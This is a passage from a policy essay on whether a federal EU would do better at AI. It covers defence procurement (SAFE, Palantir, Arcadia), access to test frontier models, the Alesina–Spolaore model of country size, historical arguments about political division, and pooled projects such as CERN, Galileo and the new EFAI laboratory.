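| Security Action for Europe (SAFE) | €150 billion in loans | First round complete; second round open for the remaining €21.3 billion |
| European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP) | €1.5 billion in grants for 2026–27 | €700 million set aside for production and €250 million for joint purchases |
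| European Defence Fund | Just over €1 billion in the 2025 round | Pays for joint research and development |

Governments adopted SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme, by qualified majority in May 2025. The EU borrows money and lends it to member states, which generally have to buy equipment together with at least one other country. The scheme's first round ended in October 2026 with a loan to Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026). France received the first €2.3 billion of its €15 billion on 4 December, according to the European Commission's *France receives first €2.3 billion payment under SAFE defence instrument* (2026).

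The EU reopened its SAFE defence loan scheme because some countries wanted less than it had expected, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine* (2026). Nine countries then asked for €12.1 billion, of which about three quarters would go to their own forces and the rest to cooperation with Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan* (2026). Countries have to repay the loans, so SAFE appeals little to those that can borrow cheaply by themselves, and Germany took no part in the first round.

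Governments can spend SAFE loans on AI only if the supplier is free to change the product's design without a foreign state's permission, which makes it hard to spend them on American systems. EDIP's grants for joint purchases are probably too small to change how governments buy, since they amount to about 0.1% of yearly equipment spending.

### Palantir and its European rivals

Commanders receive more data from satellites, drones, radars and soldiers than they can read. Battlefield software combines this data into one picture and helps them choose targets. NATO bought Palantir's Maven system for this purpose in 2025, in a process that took about six months. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising the alliance, said Palantir had "no real competitor" able to deliver as quickly, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO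 Says*.

Germany's armed forces have decided against Palantir for now. Their cyber chief, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, said in April 2026 that he could not let a company's staff into the national database, as Burger reported for Reuters. The military is comparing 30 AI tools and expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Germany will therefore wait much longer than NATO did for a working system.

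The German military still buys some American technology. In 2025 its IT company ordered cloud software from Google that runs in the IT company's own data centres, with no connection to Google's network. The United States could stop updates but could not switch the system off remotely.

France is developing its own battlefield system, Arcadia. In July 2026 Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised a common digital system for European defence with Arcadia as the starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By September, Politico had seen internal German notes warning that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Brussels had refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest. German officials want to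 keep building a national platform that can exchange data with the French one.

Arcadia is good evidence for a federal buyer, because two governments agree on what they need but may still pay for it twice. Their joint fighter jet project had the same problem and collapsed in June 2026. In *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*, Noll (2026) blames national industrial interests. Airbus had earlier told DW, the German broadcaster, that the countries could build separate aircraft and still share drones, sensors and digital systems. The US government did not have this problem in 2025, when it chose Boeing over Lockheed Martin to build its next fighter.

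Separate buyers sometimes make the same choice. France's domestic intelligence service decided in June 2026 to replace Palantir with ChapsVision, according to TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract in push for digital sovereignty*, and its German counterpart has also picked ChapsVision. But Euronews reports that police in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia use a limited version of Palantir's software. Germany is a federation, but its states choose their own police software, as the members of a federal EU would.

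Many defence ministries are now looking for alternatives to Palantir, according to *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026). Some officials say no European company yet matches Palantir's scale and operational experience, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* (The Jerusalem Post). An order from a federal EU would give one of these companies the scale, but it would still need years to gain the experience.

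### Testing dangerous models

Governments also need to know what the most dangerous AI models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute quickly tested Anthropic's first Mythos model in April 2026, while Germany's cybersecurity agency talked to Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents and run its own evaluations, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). These powers are less useful when a developer keeps a model off the European market, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that the EU lacks a secure testing body that developers and security agencies trust. Britain has one, and agreed in 2024 to test models jointly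 with the United States.

In early June 2026 the EU reached a deal with Anthropic to give its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The American export order followed within days, and ENISA began testing about three months late and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A source told Techzine that the British institute didn't get version 5.1 either, so having a single government and good testers doesn't guarantee access.

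The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to support a European evaluation body in 2027. By the end of 2026, it also wants a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity and a guide to how developers should give European organisations access to their models. The guide will not bind developers, but it should set out how the EU would respond if a company or foreign government withdrew a model.

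The EU can build a laboratory to test AI models without becoming a federation, but it can't order national secret services to share intelligence. To judge whether a model could help someone shut down a power grid, testers need to know the grid's weaknesses, and much of that information is classified. The EU's intelligence analysis centre receives only what national services choose to send. Services also follow a rule that whoever supplies a secret decides who else may see it, so a Dutch agency can't pass American intelligence to Spain without American permission. A federal service could share its own secrets freely with its testers but would still need American consent to share American ones. The United States might also share less with a federal service than it now does with a few trusted national services.

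### Dependence on American protection

*Mario Draghi in Aachen and the Speech on the Future of Europe* (The Conservative, 2026) reports that Draghi said in Aachen that Europe can no longer take American protection for granted. The United States supplies much of Europe's satellite intelligence, missile warning and air transport, and provides its main nuclear guarantee. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing Kyiv to negotiate. European governments have to consider that Washington could withhold similar support from them during a trade dispute.

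The think tank Bruegel and the Kiel Institute estimated in February 2025 that Europe would need 300,000 more soldiers and at least €250 billion more a year to replace the American contribution. National governments are already finding much of the money. On current trends, the European Defence Agency expects their defence spending to reach €547 billion by 2029, nearly €200 billion more than in 2024, though inflation explains part of the increase. But Bruegel and the Kiel Institute also noted that 300,000 American soldiers under one command are more effective than the same number of Europeans spread over 29 national armies. A federation would help more with unifying command than with raising money. It would still have to build the satellites and aircraft before its trade negotiators could take greater risks with Washington.

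### One budget, buyer, service and command

A federal defence ministry would command about 1.4 million soldiers and have a budget 45% the size of the American one. It could choose one battlefield system, train it on data from all its forces, and pay for it out of one budget. Its commanders could use the system without approval from 27 governments. If the ministry also spent about 13% of its budget on research and development, as the United States does, it would invest some €54 billion a year instead of €17 billion, though national governments could do this now.

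Large buyers can also waste years. The Pentagon planned a single cloud contract worth up to $10 billion and gave it to Microsoft in 2019. Amazon sued, the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, and it eventually divided the work among four companies in December 2022. France, with one defence ministry, has had long delays with Artemis, another military data system, according to The Wald Brief, in *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*

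### NATO, nuclear weapons and neutral states

NATO already helps separate armies fight together, as many governments would point out. Its standards let armies with different equipment exchange data and ammunition, and 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to the alliance. A French and a German battlefield system could work together if both followed these standards. But the standards don't give a European supplier a large order, and NATO's top commander in Europe has always been American. A federation would probably keep the standards and do its own buying.

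Nuclear weapons are harder to fit into a federation. France is the only EU member with them, and its president alone decides on their use. If France kept them, the rest of the federation would still rely on Paris or Washington for nuclear protection, and American leverage would continue. Transferring them to the federation might be legal under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 the US government held that a new European federation could inherit a member's nuclear status if it controlled all its own defence and related foreign policy. The full federation would meet that condition, but a looser defence union would not. French voters would still have to accept that a president from another country could order a nuclear strike.

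Members also disagree about using force. Austria, Ireland and Malta are neutral. Ireland spends about 0.2% of its GDP on defence, and Poland more than 4%. Austria has led a campaign for a treaty to limit weapons that choose their own targets, while Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. A federal army would need one policy on autonomous weapons, and either group could find it unacceptable. Estonians might worry that a majority living far from Russia would respond too slowly to an attack on Estonia.

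A single intelligence service would concentrate surveillance power just as AI makes it easier to search through millions of people's records. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down rules on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg because they let police use it too easily. A federal court could impose similar limits on a federal service, and one parliamentary committee might supervise it better than 27 national systems supervise cooperation between their services today. But a government that wanted to spy on its opponents would need to control only one service to reach people in every member state. A federation could divide the work among several agencies, as the United States does with its 18 intelligence organisations, but this would bring back some of the barriers to sharing that a single service was meant to remove.

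## Whether larger political units do better at technology

A federal army would cost less per person than 27 national ones, but more people would have to live with military decisions they disliked. Alesina and Spolaore (1997) used this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* to work out how many countries there should be. Their model is a way to test the federalist idea that some things, perhaps including frontier AI, have become too expensive for a medium-sized country to buy alone.

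### A model of the size of countries

The model spreads the world's population evenly along a line. People who live far apart also want different things from their government. Each country covers part of the line, with its government in the middle. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, write a person's utility, or well-being, as:

U = z − t − gl

Here z is income, t is tax, l is the person's distance from the government, and g is how much that distance bothers people. Every government costs the same amount, K, however many people share it. People in large countries therefore pay less tax, but on average they are further from their government, and it does less of what they want.

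If the world has N equal countries and its population counts as 1, each person pays NK in tax. The average person also loses g/4N, because the average distance is a quarter of a country's width. The sum of the two is smallest when:

N = √(g/4K)

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, get the same result for a world with completely free trade. If g is 400 and K is 1, the best number of countries is ten. If K rises to 4, the best number falls to five. The average person would then lose 50 with ten countries, including 40 in tax, and 40 with five countries, including 20 in tax.

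So when fixed costs (K) rise fourfold, the best number of countries halves. If 27 governments were right for Europe today, 13 or 14 would be right after such a rise, and fixed costs would have to grow about 365-fold before one country was better than two. K also includes everything else a government must pay for regardless of population, such as courts, embassies and a tax office, so even if AI became a hundred times more expensive, K might rise much less. But the formula allows only one level of government. A federation can share an army and leave schools to its members, so it loses less from distance than the formula implies.

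Alesina and Spolaore also add the risk of conflict. When people from different countries meet, they may have to fight over resources worth e to each of them, and the country that spends more on defence gets the larger share. If conflict has probability p and people vote on borders, the number of countries becomes:

N = √((g − pe)/2K)

A more dangerous world therefore has fewer and larger countries. Alesina and Spolaore count trade bargaining as a kind of conflict, so their model supports Draghi's view that outside pressure is a reason to unite. But the threat has to be very large, since pe must reach three quarters of g before the number of countries halves.

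Trade affects the result too. In the 2004 version, a country's long-run output per person is proportional to ω + (1 − ω)S, where S is the country's share of the world's population and ω runs from 0 for no foreign trade to 1 for completely free trade. The EU has about 5.5% of the world's people and the Netherlands 0.2%. If ω is 0.9, a united EU would be only 0.6% richer per person than an independent Netherlands, but if ω is 0.3, it would be 12% richer. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg tested this prediction in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* and found that the economic benefits of size depend on how open countries are to trade.

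Export controls on chips and models lower ω for AI, which is a good argument for a larger Europe. But Dutch companies already sell in the single market, so they get part of the benefit of size without a federation.

### When voters reject a worthwhile union

People don't necessarily vote for the best number of countries, and without conflict, voting in the model produces about 41% too many. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) explains the problem using three equal regions called North, Centre and South. Suppose that the fixed costs of government are €300 per person in a separate region and €100 in a union, so uniting saves everyone €200. The union follows the Centre's wishes because that compromise wins a vote, but people in the North and South dislike it as much as losing €250, so both regions vote to leave. Yet for every three people, one from each region, the union saves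 €600, while the dissatisfaction in the North and South is equivalent to losing only €500.

The Centre could pay the North and South to stay. If each person in the Centre gave up €167, each person in the other two regions would receive €83, and everyone would be €33 better off than if the regions were independent. But the North and South would have to trust the Centre to keep paying after they had given up their independence. The Netherlands would face the same problem if it handed control of ASML's export licences to a federal authority in return for a promise of compensation.

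In a review of *The Size of Nations*, a later book by Alesina and Spolaore, Friedman calls the general difficulty the "one size fits all" problem. Spolaore points out that it doesn't arise with private goods. One company can use Mistral's model while its neighbour uses an American one, but both must obey the same AI law.

*Globalization and Political Geography* (Etro 2003) gives no general reason to think that Europe's countries are too small. In its model, voters choose how much their governments spend, and countries can then end up too large as well as too small. They are more likely to be too large if governments mainly provide things that people can't easily buy for themselves, such as defence.

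### Who pays for frontier AI

Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, because the developer pays the same whether a million people use the model or a billion. The cost of running it rises with use, because each additional user needs more computing power. In Alesina and Spolaore's economic model, a government pays the fixed cost by taxing its own citizens, but AI companies pay most of the cost of training and charge customers all over the world. A developer in San Francisco can spread that cost over users in Lyon and Osaka as long as trade stays open.

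These costs are rising fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If such sites were the main fixed cost of government, and their cost kept pace with their capacity, the best number of countries would halve every 14 months. So far, however, companies such as Microsoft and Meta have paid for the largest sites without countries having to merge.

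Governments have to pay for what companies won't supply, such as independent tests of dangerous models and secure computers for the armed forces. Britain funds its AI Security Institute on its own, so a medium-sized country can evidently afford the tests. A reserve European frontier model would be far more expensive, because few customers would pay for it while better American models were on sale. A larger state could bear that cost more easily.

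### Nine countries compared

Alesina and colleagues take technological progress as given in their model, so it can't show whether large countries invent more. They report that population by itself explains little about economic growth. Singapore, for example, with three million people, grew faster than any other country between 1960 and 1990.

| Country | Population | Position in AI | Factors other than size |
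|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | Leads in models, chip design and computing capacity | Venture capital, immigrant researchers, early cloud companies |
| China | 1.4 billion | Second in models, short of advanced chips | Plentiful electricity, large internet companies, American export controls |
| India | 1.5 billion | Many engineers and users, no leading frontier developer | Low incomes; many engineers work abroad |
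| Japan | 123 million | Wafers, chemicals and chipmaking tools, no leading frontier developer | Old electronics industry, little venture capital |
| Britain | 70 million | Google DeepMind's headquarters and Arm's processor designs | Strong universities, foreign owners |
| South Korea | 52 million | Most of the fast memory for AI chips | Industrial groups that keep investing in bad years |
| Taiwan | 23 million | Manufactures most advanced chips | Early state investment, engineers with American experience |
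| Netherlands | 18 million | ASML's lithography machines | German and American suppliers |
| Israel | 10 million | Networking technology for AI data centres | Military research, foreign investors |

India and Japan are large countries with single governments, but neither has a leading AI developer. Japan is also rich, yet the first four companies it approved to run its government cloud were all American. It added a Japanese company, Sakura Internet, only in 2023, on condition that it met the remaining technical requirements. In Britain, the competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the cloud market, so British customers depend on American cloud companies about as heavily as EU customers do. These cases are evidence against political division being a main cause of Europe's weakness.

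Federalists can reply that Japan's economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's, and Britain's is slightly smaller. Apart from the United States, no rich country has an economy of the EU's size under one government, so nobody can observe how a second one would do at technology.

The small countries on the list succeeded by becoming very good at one step of the supply chain and trading for the rest. Israel's main contribution came from Mellanox, whose equipment connects thousands of processors so they can work together. Nvidia bought the company for about $7 billion in 2020. Large countries have to trade too. In the debate with Barkin, Bradford argued that even the largest powers cannot locate the whole supply chain within their borders.

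Nine cases are too few to isolate the effect of size. The United States has a federal government, but it also differs from the EU in language, immigration and the age of its technology companies. The small countries are on the list because they succeeded, while Portugal and New Zealand are just as independent and have no comparable position. A larger population has more chances of producing a company like ASML, whether or not borders divide it. A fairer test would therefore compare 27 countries with one state of the same total size and wealth, but there is no historical example of such a pair.

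### China's chip shortage

Despite its strong central government, China remains far short of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside.

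Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the three buildings operating at the site in November 2026 held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Horinger site so far at $6.4 billion and expects its capacity to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

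China's main shortage is of fast memory, not electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's vast expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much fast memory as Huawei can use, and that in 2028 it will have 11 times as much. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

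Huawei tries to compensate by connecting up to 15,488 chips in one cluster. It still cannot meet demand at home and has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its best ways of expanding. A European federation would face these controls only if it fell out with Washington, which is when it would most need autonomy.

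### Capital, talent and early platforms

Some of America's advantages come from its companies and could exist in a smaller country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditionally strong in supercomputing, now have only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. It attributes the change to the dominance of large American companies.

DeepMind's founders started it in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The sale gave their team far more money and computing power. Britain had the researchers but no company that could pay for their experiments. European venture capital might have kept DeepMind independent for longer, but DeepMind would still have needed a cloud company's data centres.

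Taiwan took another route with TSMC, founded in 1987 by Morris Chang, who grew up in China and had spent 25 years at the American company Texas Instruments. The Taiwanese government provided nearly half of the initial capital, and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. A small country could afford this in the 1980s, but a leading chip factory now costs $20 billion or more. That is an argument for larger states, at least where private investors won't pay.

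China's internet companies grew large partly because the government kept Google and Facebook out. India, Japan and South Korea let them in. American platforms became dominant in India and Japan, but South Korea's own search engine, Naver, stayed ahead of Google for many years. Having a home-grown platform therefore depends on more than size or protection. A federation could exclude American platforms to make room for European ones, but a smaller country could do the same if it was willing to accept the retaliation.

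### Inventors who could go elsewhere

Several historians argue that political division helped make Europe inventive. In *The European Miracle* (1981), Eric Jones contrasted Europe's competing states with Asia's large empires, where one bad decision at the centre could hold back a much larger area. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division after the fall of the western Roman Empire was essential to its later economic growth. No ruler managed to unite Europe again, while one dynasty after another reunited China.

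Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), focuses more on thinkers. A writer banned by one king could move to another country or print his books there, and rulers rarely cooperated well enough to stop him.

Inventors and explorers could also seek support in another state. Friedrich Koenig failed to find enough support for his steam-powered printing press in Germany and Russia, so he built it in London, where *The Times* began using it in 1814. Christopher Columbus got ships from Spain after Portugal had refused him. Portugal's experts were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia, but he reached America because a second government backed his mistaken plan. In China, the imperial court sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean from 1405. When it stopped the voyages in 1433, the admirals had no other Chinese ruler to ask for support.

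Several smaller governments can have an advantage over one large one because they can try different approaches. If each approach to a technical problem has a 30% chance of working, and three governments independently try different ones, at least one will succeed 66% of the time. A single government that backs only one approach will succeed 30% of the time, unless spending three times as much improves its chances. In AI it might, because a model trained with a third of the computing power may not be competitive. A large government could also pay for three approaches itself, but it would have to resist choosing a winner early.

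At the end of the 1960s, Soviet leaders decided to base the country's main line of computers on IBM's System/360 rather than on Soviet designs. Soviet engineers then spent years copying machines that IBM had already improved.

Separate decisions also make mistakes easier to notice. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. People in the other 26 member states kept using it, so Italians could see the benefits they had lost.

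### Shared ideas and rival firms

Political division can't fully explain Europe's success, because India was also divided for long periods. China was very inventive under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of the country from 960, and it had movable type centuries before Gutenberg. But the Song had powerful rivals to the north, so historians can use this example to argue that either unity or rivalry helps invention. Europe's rivalries also led to centuries of war, which destroyed much of what people had built.

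Mokyr argues that Europe combined political division with a common market for ideas. Scholars wrote to each other across borders, at first mostly in Latin, and a discovery in one country could make its author famous in all of them. The EU is closer to this than a federation would be, since it has a common market and separate governments. But frontier AI models cost a company billions of euros to develop, whereas a scholar in 1650 could work with little more than books and a patron.

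Rival firms within one country can also give inventors somewhere else to go. In 1957 eight engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor company in California and founded a competitor, Fairchild, nearby. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and raised money in the United States. China also has some of this rivalry, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. On this evidence, a European federation with plenty of private investors could be as inventive as separate states.

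However, competition between firms doesn't protect them from their government's mistakes. When the United States barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no other American government to appeal to. A European company that fails to get a grant or a permit in one member state can still try another. In a full federation, it would have fewer governments to apply to, especially for export licences.

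A federation can keep some of this choice by leaving its members free to spend their own money. In 2004, three years after the US government restricted funding for embryonic stem cell research, Californians voted to borrow $3 billion to pay for it themselves. The members of a European federation would keep their own taxes and could do the same, although few could afford to train a frontier model.

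## Pooling power without a federation

Countries that can't afford a frontier model alone could pay for one together while keeping their own armies, taxes and vetoes. If smaller arrangements like this can protect Europe as well as a federation would, the fourth premise of the federalist argument is wrong.

Governments can pool power in four ways without federating. They can use a treaty procedure called enhanced cooperation, sign an agreement outside the EU treaties, set up a joint body for one task, or work with countries outside the EU.

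### Enhanced cooperation

Enhanced cooperation lets at least nine member states adopt an EU law that binds only them. The Commission has to propose the cooperation, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council have to authorise it. The treaties allow this only as a last resort, when the EU as a whole can't agree within a reasonable time. The participating countries pay, unless all 27 agree to use the EU budget. One opposing government can't stop the others, except in foreign policy, where authorisation needs unanimity. A group can't use the procedure for tariffs or other matters on which only the EU may legislate.

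Governments argued for decades about a single European patent, mostly over which languages it should use. In 2011, 25 of them got permission to go ahead without Spain and Italy, which challenged the decision in court and lost. The patent also needed a new court, and national parliaments had to ratify a separate agreement to create it. As a result, the patent became available only in June 2023, in 17 countries.

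Taxes are harder because tax laws need unanimity even among the participants. Eleven governments got permission in 2013 to tax financial transactions but never agreed on the details. Countries that stay out can also delay a group that needs the EU budget, as Hungary did with the loan to Ukraine, even though it had no liability for it.

Enhanced cooperation would be a good way to remove some of the barriers start-ups face. If Portugal, Spain, France, Belgium, Germany and four other countries taxed employee shares the same way, the start-up from Lisbon would need only one share plan for its staff.

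### Agreements outside the treaties

Willing governments can also sign an ordinary international agreement, as long as it doesn't conflict with EU law. Countries that stay out can't block it and don't pay for it. But each country joining usually has to ratify it, so its parliament can delay that country's entry or, depending on the terms, the whole agreement.

The five countries that signed the Schengen Agreement in 1985 took until 1995 to stop checking passports at their shared borders, because they first had to agree on visas and build a common police database. The EU absorbed the agreement into its own law in 1999. Other countries wanted to join because travellers and lorry drivers could see the benefit. But members kept the right to bring back checks, and Germany extended them to all its land borders in September 2024.

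Draghi's model for "pragmatic federalism" is the euro, but the countries that wanted the euro could create it only with the consent of those that didn't. It required a new treaty, signed at Maastricht in 1992, which all 12 members at the time had to ratify, including Britain and Denmark, which kept their own currencies. Danish voters rejected the treaty at first and accepted it a year later, after Denmark had obtained exemptions. Eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999. Their central bank has real authority because it sets interest rates by majority and no government may give it orders.

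### CERN, Airbus, Galileo and Gaia-X

A joint body is easier to set up when it has one clear task. Twelve countries agreed in 1953 to found CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and its first accelerator started in 1957. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though members try to reach consensus. CERN succeeded because no European country could afford to build such machines alone and no company wanted to.

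Airbus began as an agreement between the French and German governments in 1969. Its first aircraft, the A300, used American engines and began carrying passengers in 1974. Sales were so poor in the mid-1970s that Airbus went more than a year without an order, and it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Governments supported it throughout with loans that it repaid from sales, and this support led to a long trade dispute with the United States. Airbus could survive a slow start because aircraft models sell for decades, and it built versions of the A300 until 2007.

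Europe built Galileo, its satellite navigation system, so that it would not depend on the American GPS. EU ministers approved its development in 2002 and expected companies to pay most of the cost of deploying it. The companies could not agree on how to divide the work or who would bear the risk, and few customers would pay for a signal when GPS was free. The private plan collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the whole cost. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late. Even so, it passes the test for autonomy, since European phones and ships can navigate without GPS. The EU owns Galileo and pays for it from the common budget, which shows how much the EU can build without a coalition or a federation.

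Gaia-X has achieved much less. Germany and France presented it in 2020 as a way to reduce dependence on American cloud companies. It became an association with hundreds of members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and wrote standards and labels for sharing data. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021. Gaia-X had no money to build a cloud and no government had promised to buy one, so it could not have replaced the American services even if its members had agreed on everything.

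### What would work for AI

The main difference between these projects and AI is how long the equipment lasts. Galileo took 14 years from approval to first services, and CERN's current accelerator took just as long from approval to first beam. If AI processors are useful for five years, a project that slow would need nearly three generations of them before it opened. An AI project that took five years, as Airbus did, would be just about tolerable if it bought its processors near the end.

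AI laboratories also compete for staff in a way that CERN does not. Physicists who want to use the world's most powerful accelerator have to work with CERN, but AI researchers who want the most computing power can join an American company, which will usually pay them more.

Galileo's financing is a useful precedent for a reserve European frontier model, which governments would probably also have to fund. Airbus's history suggests that they could start with American components and still build a strong position. But Washington did not try to stop Airbus from buying engines, and an AI project that depended on Nvidia would face a greater risk of being cut off.

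### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission to build a joint AI laboratory. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the non-profit laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Its founding private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years.

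EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that groups of three or more member states can use with the Commission's approval. Its seven founders would have been too few for enhanced cooperation.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million processor-hours of computing a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 processors continuously, or only about half of the JUPITER supercomputer. The private funding of €800 million over five years is also modest, at less than half of what Mistral raised in a single round in September 2025.

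EFAI therefore has little chance of catching up by training larger versions of today's models, and its founders say they want to go beyond large language models. They want research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. This is a sensible use of limited money, because a cheaper way to build AI would help Europe more than another second-rate chatbot. But EFAI plans to work in the open, so American and Chinese companies, which have far more processors, could use its discoveries too.

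The laboratory is already late. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, which discusses an earlier version of the plan, projected a launch in the first quarter of 2026, but Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that work should begin in the second quarter of 2027. CFG did not want the governing board to decide by consensus, and it suggested bringing in partners from Canada, Switzerland and Britain, but all seven founding governments are in the EU. CFG also warns that the cost of developing frontier models rises 3.5-fold every year, so a budget fixed for five years will soon buy much less progress.

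Ursula von der Leyen called the gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness. But companies would own the gigafactories and rent out most of their capacity, whereas CERN's members pay for its machines and scientists share the results. CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to develop AI models with Mistral, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

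### Smaller groups and company projects

France and Germany have tried to lead a wider group, hosting a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025 with ministers from 23 member states. Companies promised to invest more than €12 billion, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* says the two governments also created a task force to define what counts as a European digital service. France and Germany still disagree about their battlefield software, so regular summits evidently don't settle who gets the work.

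In January 2026 Germany also brought together the finance ministers of France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, which with Germany are the EU's six largest economies. The agenda included capital markets, defence spending and raw materials. The group has no treaty or budget of its own. Its members have about 70% of the EU's population, more than enough to meet the population requirement for a qualified majority, but they would need nine more governments to pass a law. Their main strength is that they can agree on a position before meeting with the other 21 member states.

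*Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 member states launched a joint industrial AI project in September 2026 and that it should bring in more than €10 billion. The project is an Important Project of Common European Interest, so the Commission relaxes its limits on state aid. Governments normally support companies in their own countries, so they don't have to agree on a common fund. This makes the project easier to start, but poorer countries can contribute less.

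Companies can also pool resources without waiting for governments. Airbus, ASML, Siemens and five other companies presented plans for industrial AI in Paris in December 2026, including a joint developer of AI chips, as *Europäische Industrie plant gemeinsamen KI-Chipentwickler für Luftfahrt* reports. The eight companies could order the chips for their own factories and products, which would give the developer the customers that Gaia-X never had. The developer would probably still need TSMC to manufacture its most advanced chips.

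EuroStack is a much larger proposal. Its supporters, who include researchers and technology companies, want European alternatives at every level from chips to software. In early 2025 a team led by the economist Francesca Bria put the cost at €300 billion over ten years, or €30 billion a year, about a third of what the 0.5% levy would raise. EuroStack has no member states or public budget of its own, but it has influenced the debate about buying European. Its breadth is a weakness because governments would have to choose which parts to fund first.

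### Austria's offer to Anthropic

Austria suggested that Europe host Anthropic while the United States was still blocking foreigners from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In late June 2026, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. He proposed exploring Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU and offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to Aaj TV's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

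Pröll named no sum and did not explain how his proposal would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes he might have meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or just a promise to keep data in Europe. Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, had proposed something similar earlier in the year, according to DW. Virkkunen had not replied publicly by 29 June, and Washington lifted the controls the next day.

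Anthropic has shown no sign of wanting to move. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, a member of Anthropic's technical staff told a European Parliament committee on 14 July that the company would keep working with the US government on a framework that customers abroad could rely on. The committee had asked for the company's head of public policy, and at least one member took her absence as a sign that Anthropic didn't care about Europe.

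A new headquarters would also do little by itself. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) points out that the company would still depend on American chips, cloud services and computing power, and that Washington needs to control only one of these to keep its influence. The US government could also block the export of existing models, since the June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. A European subsidiary with its own copies of the weights and its own data centre would be valuable, but Washington would have to allow the transfer first.

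### Canada and other partners

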